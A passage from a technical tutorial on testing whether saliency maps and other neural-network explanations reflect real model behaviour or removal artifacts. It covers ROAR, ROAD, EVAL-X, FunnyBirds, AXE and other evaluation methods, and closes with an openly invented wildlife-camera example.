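An edited state that is far from every natural state can be harmless if the difference does not affect later layers, while one close to a natural state can still activate a hidden pathway, as in many of Liu and Chen's tests. Whether a hidden pathway matters depends on what the researcher claims to have shown.

The patch in case 1 of the small ReLU network makes the network output A. This is good evidence that adding the vector can control the output, and Liu and Chen accept that unnatural activity may be fine for claims of this kind. It is not evidence that the network normally recognises A this way, because $u_3$ never fires for a natural A. An edit that the next layer cancels out is harmless for a claim about that layer's output, but it can still mislead someone studying what a single weight in that layer does. Grant and colleagues therefore reject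 the idea of a complete list of harmless edits, because the list would depend on the claim. A researcher may even want to make an edit that should have no effect, to check that it has none.

The same applies to scores that summarise many edits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines such a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of edits. If each part of a state has a 10% chance of being swapped, the edits are much milder than at 50%, so scores from the two settings support different claims even if the model and the explanation are the same.

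Which internal states count as natural can also change. If a developer releases a model with a mean-difference vector permanently switched on, the edited states become part of normal use. Users will then run into the hidden change from A to C whenever the context value is high enough, so it is no longer an artifact of the experiment.

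## How to test an explanation for artifacts

A mask that highlights a dog's face can depend on an artifact even though it looks less suspicious than one that highlights empty sky. Looking at a few examples is therefore a weak test, though a common one. Nauta and Trienes (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found that one in three papers evaluated explanations with anecdotal evidence alone.

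The usual numerical test deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again, and counts a large drop in accuracy or confidence as a good score. But if the explanation is a mask produced by an artifact, deletion can trigger the same artifact and give the mask a good score.

### Removing features and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works like this:

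1. Train a network, and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour. Make further versions of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. For each version, train new networks from scratch on the changed training images and measure their accuracy on the changed test images. Hooker and colleagues trained five each time and averaged the results.
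4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels. A good method should lower the accuracy more than random choice does.

The new networks are trained on images with average-coloured pixels, so such images are no longer outside their training distribution. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the ordinary network couldn't use it.

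They tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients (which adds up gradients between a black image and the photograph) did no better than random choice, although all three had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both add noise to the image 15 times and compute a gradient map each time. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared maps, while VarGrad takes the variance of the original maps.

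### A score for the method, not the mask

ROAR scores an explanation method over a whole dataset. The retrained networks learn from more than a million masks, so their accuracy can't show whether the mask for one photograph is right.

The retrained models are also not the network that someone wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. When two features are redundant, like the lender's two identical entries, a retrained model can do without the one that the original used, so a correct explanation may get the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend watching for a sudden drop in accuracy as one removes more features.

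Their own test on artificial data has a similar complication. They generated 16 features by the formula

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $a$ is zero for all but four features. They then ranked the other twelve features first, as the worst possible explanation. Without retraining, removing these twelve quickly lowered the accuracy of a linear model. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all twelve were gone, which Hooker and colleagues count in favour of ROAR.

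However, the noise $\eta$ is common to all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve to cancel it in the other four. Suppose $x_1 = z/10 + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$. Then $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$, but $x_1 - x_2$ is exactly $z/10$. The original model generally gives such features non-zero weights, so a ranking that includes them isn't simply wrong about that model. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features alone. ROAR correctly identified where the label information is, but it didn't measure what the original model computes.

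### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also introduces a new problem, because the position of a mask can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and an explanation method covers the object perfectly with a grey patch every time. A retrained network can get every answer right by checking which side the patch is on, so the perfect masks get the worst score.

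Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, express this with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much one learns about $B$ from knowing $A$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. $I(C;x' \mid M)$ is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. $I(C;M)$ is the information in the shape of the mask, and $I(C;M \mid x')$ is what the mask would add to the information already in the picture. If every removed pixel has the same colour, the picture shows which pixels were removed, so $I(C;M \mid x')$ is zero and the left side includes all of $I(C;M)$. In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain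 0 bits and the mask contains 1 bit, all of which the retrained network gets.

Rong and colleagues trained a network on real masks alone to see how much the masks reveal about the label. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for full pictures. Carter and colleagues' 5% fragments probably contained information about the label in the same way.

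### Filling the gaps less visibly

As a remedy, Rong and colleagues propose ROAD ("remove and debias"), which makes the mask harder to detect. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. When some of those neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It also adds a little noise to keep a network from recognising the exact averages.

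One study compared how eight attribution methods ranked under different versions of the pixel-removal test. The test can start with the pixels a method rates most important, and removing these should sharply reduce the model's performance if the method is good. It can also start with the least important pixels, whose removal should have almost no effect. Ideally, the same methods would rank highest in both orders.

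| Rankings compared | One fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most important first and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

*Rank correlations on CIFAR-10, from Rong and colleagues. A value of 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.*

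With a fixed colour, the two orders of removal gave unrelated rankings, and one method came last of four in one order and first in the other. With the new fill, retraining barely affected the ranking, so Rong and colleagues skip retraining, which cuts the time to evaluate a method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Consistent rankings can still be wrong. Without retraining, the original network processes smeared pictures that it never saw in training, and a bias common to all versions of the test would make their rankings agree. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found such a bias. The study post-processed attribution maps without using the model or the data, so the maps couldn't gain information about the model, but their ROAR scores often improved. Blurrier masks tended to score better on three image datasets, and the same pattern appeared with ROAD. *Fine-Grained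 Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar case, in which smoothing a method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of two smoother methods.

A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.89, so a network can largely reconstruct scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. Removing a solid patch takes away those neighbours too. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects. The coarse masks of Fong and Vedaldi would have the same advantage, whether or not they describe the network better.

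Choosing the training masks independently of the explanation also avoids the leak. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) deletes patches independently of the image's content and label, and matches the training images to the test images. The mask then contains no information about the class, so $I(C;M) = 0$. F-Fidelity similarly fine-tunes the model on inputs with random parts hidden. In the test, it hides only a random subset of the features that the explanation ranks highest, so that no input has more missing than the inputs used for fine-tuning. Both approaches evaluate a network trained on incomplete inputs, which may rely on different features from the original network.

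### A separate evaluator

Some explanation methods train a selector network to pick a few important pixels and a predictor network to predict the class from those pixels. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that the selector can learn to encode the class in which pixels it picks. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, whose position can stand for "3" even though one pixel can't show what a 3 looks like. The paper also proves that when training penalises the number of selected pixels, the best solution never needs more than one, provided that the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

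ROAR can't detect the code, because the retrained network would simply learn it. Jethani and colleagues therefore propose EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked pictures. Each pixel has a 50% chance of staying, whatever the picture shows, so the positions carry no message. The evaluator $q$ learns to solve

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y \mid m(x, r))\bigr],$$

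where $r$ is the random mask and $m(x, r)$ the masked picture. After training, one gives it the pixels that the explanation selected.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

*Results on handwritten digits, from Jethani and colleagues. REAL-X is their own method and trains its predictor on random masks. BASE-X is a version that trains the two networks together. A network that sees the full picture reaches 97.8%.*

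The evaluator can also receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. A digit has 784 pixels, so a random mask nearly always leaves between 350 and 434 visible. A picture with one visible pixel is far outside that range, so part of the drop to 11.4% could be an artifact of the evaluator. This hardly matters for one pixel, because even an ideal evaluator couldn't do well, but it could matter for selections of 20 or 50 pixels. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar results.

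The evaluator also predicts the true label, so it tests whether the selected pixels are informative about digits. Testing an explanation of a particular classifier would require training the evaluator on that classifier's outputs instead. The evaluator would then estimate the same averages as conditional removal, so it could count features as important even if the classifier ignores them.

### Data with a known answer

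If researchers write the rule that generates the data, they know which features an explanation should include. Jethani and colleagues generated points with eleven features, where the sign of $x_{11}$ decides which group of other features determines the label. A correct explanation therefore always includes $x_{11}$. REAL-X included it for every point, while the other three methods included it for only 24% to 62% of the points. They could leave it out because the predictor could infer its sign from which group they selected.

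On one of these datasets, EVAL-X accuracy was almost the same for REAL-X (68.6%) and BASE-X (68.5%), although BASE-X had left out $x_{11}$ for 65% of the points. Checking the selected features against the known answer revealed this omission, which was barely visible in the accuracy. The check also showed that REAL-X selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections compared with 1.3% for BASE-X.

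FunnyBirds applies the idea to images, using computer-generated cartoon birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, so there is no need to cover the beak with a grey square or blur it. If the training pictures include birds with missing parts, the changed picture is also in-distribution. One can then compare how much the model's output drops without the beak with how much importance the explanation gives the beak.

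As with the outliers that Frye and colleagues generated, we know from the rule behind the data only what a model should have learned, not how it works. FunnyBirds partly avoids this problem because it measures how the trained model responds when a part is missing. But a method that works on cartoon birds may still fail on photographs, where objects are harder to separate into parts.

### Metrics and models that agree on real data

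Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which explanation method is most faithful. They also cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) test metrics that score explanations. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside or behave differently on unusual inputs. They took models that base their decisions on race or gender and altered them to respond to a harmless feature instead on the artificial inputs used by LIME and SHAP. Predictions for real people stayed nearly the same. They then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected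 feature and some naming the harmless one, and compared the scores each metric gave them. Metrics that change a feature and measure the effect on the output often gave a higher score to the false explanation, which named the harmless feature. AXE, a metric that Rawal and colleagues designed, consistently gave a higher score to the true one.

AXE tests an explanation without running the model on changed inputs. For each record, it keeps only the features with the highest importance in the explanation, finds the real records most similar on those features, and predicts the output from the model's outputs for those similar records. An explanation scores well if this prediction is usually right.

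This makes AXE immune to the attack, since the altered models behave differently only on inputs that AXE doesn't use. But it has the same limit as other methods that use only real data: it gives "$x_1$ matters" and "$x_2$ matters" the same perfect score for the lender's model.

### Agreement between halves of the data

A simpler test is to split the data in two at random and check whether both halves give the same explanation. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did this in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, where each explanation is a small set of concepts, such as "harbour" for pictures of ships. For each picture, they looked for sets of concepts that are enough to keep the label, and for sets whose removal from the network's internal state changes the label. They then listed the $K$ most frequent explanations in each half and divided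 the number that appear on both lists by the number that appear on either. If two lists of five have four entries in common, the score is $4/6 \approx 0.67$.

The most frequent explanations were stable in most cases, and Canizales and colleagues point out that such agreement is very unlikely to arise by chance. But an artifact could produce it if removing a concept disturbs the network in the same way for every picture, because both halves would then contain the same false explanation. Some of the explanations that applied to the most pictures look doubtful, such as "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of annual crops. These may reflect a real quirk of the classifier or a poor translation of its internal state into words.

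Another useful test is whether an explanation also applies to images it shouldn't fit. When Canizales and colleagues mixed images from several classes and kinds of error, each explanation covered a much smaller share of them. An explanation that applied equally well to ships and deer would more likely come from the explanation method than from the classifier.

Split-half agreement is harder to measure for pixel masks because an object, such as a dog, is in a different place in every photograph. Measuring it requires features that can be matched across photographs, such as the marked eyes and feet that Fong and Vedaldi used.

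### Neighbours made from real data

Another common check is whether an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Adding random noise is the easiest way to change the input, but the noise may create combinations of feature values that never occur in real data, and the explanation may then change for that reason alone.

Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, build the neighbours from real records instead. They group the data into clusters of about ten and represent each cluster by its medoid, the real record closest to all the others. To make a neighbour of a record $x$, they find the medoid of its cluster, pick one of that medoid's five nearest fellow medoids at random, and move each feature a little towards it:

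$$\tilde{x}_j = (1 - \lambda_j)\,x_j + \lambda_j\,x^M_j.$$

Here $x^M$ is the chosen medoid and $\lambda_j$ is a random number that averages 0.05. A temperature of 2 degrees would typically move to 1.7 if the medoid's temperature is −4. They make at least 100 neighbours, discard those that get a different label from $x$, and average the rank correlations between the explanation of $x$ and the explanations of the remaining neighbours.

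One test used a network that predicts frost in Poland from eight weather variables. Only 1% of the records were frost events, and the choice between noise and medoids mattered most for these. With medoids, the average correlation for frost events ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 across four explanation methods.

The neighbours may not be natural, because each feature moves by its own random amount. A neighbour of the lender's file $(1,1)$ could be $(0.97, 0.93)$, which is as impossible as $(0,1)$, though much closer to a real file. Projecting an internal state onto the convex hull of natural ones has the same problem. Discarding neighbours whose label changes also removes the cases where the explanation is most likely to change. Stability is also weak evidence that an explanation is true, since a method that always returns the same ranking would get a perfect score.

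### A working procedure

No single test is enough, but the tests have different weaknesses, so combining them can narrow down what an explanation depends on. The following procedure combines methods from this and earlier sections and is not a published protocol. It suits claims about how a model behaves in normal use. Someone who wants to know what the function computes on any input can skip the last two steps.

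1. **State the claim and its range.** Write down which feature matters, for which inputs, and by how much, before running any test. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only together with its assumptions, so the statement should include what replaces the removed features. This step exposes no artifact, but without it any result can look like a success. A clear claim can still be false.

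2. **Repeat with a different replacement.** If a region matters under blur but not under grey or generated content, the effect may come from the blur. Agreement leaves open an artifact that all the fills cause. Disagreement isn't conclusive either, because a generative model may have put the evidence back.

3. **Jitter and simplify the mask.** Shift the mask by a few pixels, and replace it with a plain shape of the same size. This exposes patterns that work only in one exact form, like the swirls on the espresso cup. It doesn't expose artifacts that a plain block triggers, like the crossword puzzle.

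4. **Compare with random explanations of equal size.** Fong and Vedaldi's transfer test on 5,000 images lacked this control. If a search tried 300 masks to find its result, the fair opponent is the best of 300 random ones, because random search alone can find impressive scores. A pass shows that the location matters. It doesn't show whether the network responds to what was there or to the hole in that place.

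5. **Retrain with another seed.** An effect that disappears in a second network trained on the same data may be an accident of the first. It may also be a true description of the first, because equally accurate models can work differently. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) trained models on 100 random splits of three datasets, and the importance of the features was stable on one of them but more variable on the other two. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared different types of model. Where four models agreed strongly on the explanation of a case, a fifth agreed with them 89.2% of the time, but where they agreed weakly it did so only 34.1% of the time. A pass leaves open artifacts that all such networks have in common.

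6. **Measure how far the changed inputs lie from real ones.** Compare the distance from each changed input to its nearest real neighbour with the same distance for untouched inputs. It is also worth comparing how often the model chooses each label, as the measure of missingness bias does. A large distance or a shift in the labels is a warning that the model may be responding to strangeness. A small distance leaves open adversarial patterns, which can be too faint to see.

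7. **Check predictions on untouched held-out inputs.** Use the explanation to predict how the model treats real inputs that nobody has edited. These inputs mustn't have played any part in training the model or tuning the explanation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) sets aside 10,103 records for this reason, and computes both the attributions and the tests on them. This step exposes any effect that occurs only in edited inputs. A pass leaves open whether the feature itself matters or something that usually accompanies it.

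### An invented example

Suppose a classifier for wildlife cameras labels a photograph "fox" with a probability of 0.92. A saliency mask highlights the fox's tail (4% of the picture) and a patch of snow behind it (2%). The claim to test is that, in winter pictures from these cameras, both the tail and the snow raise the probability of "fox". The numbers are invented.

| Test | Tail | Snow |
|---|---|---|
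| Probability of "fox" after blurring the region | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| After filling it with grey | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| After filling it with generated content | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| After blurring a plain ellipse, averaged over small shifts | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Random ellipses, out of 200, with at least as large a drop | 3 | 71 |
| Drop from the same ellipse in four retrained networks | 0.39 to 0.52 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
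| Real photographs at least as far from their nearest neighbour as the blurred one | 4% | 9% |
| Average probability in untouched photographs with and without the feature | 0.90 and 0.71 | 0.88 and 0.87 |

*Invented results for an invented mask.*

The snow passes the test with a grey fill, so someone who tried only one other fill would have kept it as an explanation. The result with generated content raises a doubt but is inconclusive, because the generator probably drew more snow. The plain ellipse gives stronger evidence, because it shrinks the drop from 0.37 to 0.06, which is no more than many random ellipses achieve. The effect therefore depended mostly on the exact shape of the mask, and it is also nearly absent in the retrained networks and in untouched photographs.

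The tail passes every comparison, but the last row is important because the blurred picture is unusual. Only 4% of real photographs lie as far from their nearest neighbour. If the last row compares 100 photographs with a visible tail and 100 with a hidden one, and the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, so a difference of 0.19 is unlikely to be chance. But blurring the tail caused a much larger drop of 0.52, so the blur may have exaggerated how much the tail matters in normal use.

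Foxes with hidden tails are often standing in tall grass, which also hides their legs. Before naming the tail as the cause, the engineers would have to find photographs in which the grass covers the legs but not the tail. A claim about normal use should no longer include the patch of snow, but the engineers may want to keep a note of it, because a smear on a camera lens could blur the same spot.
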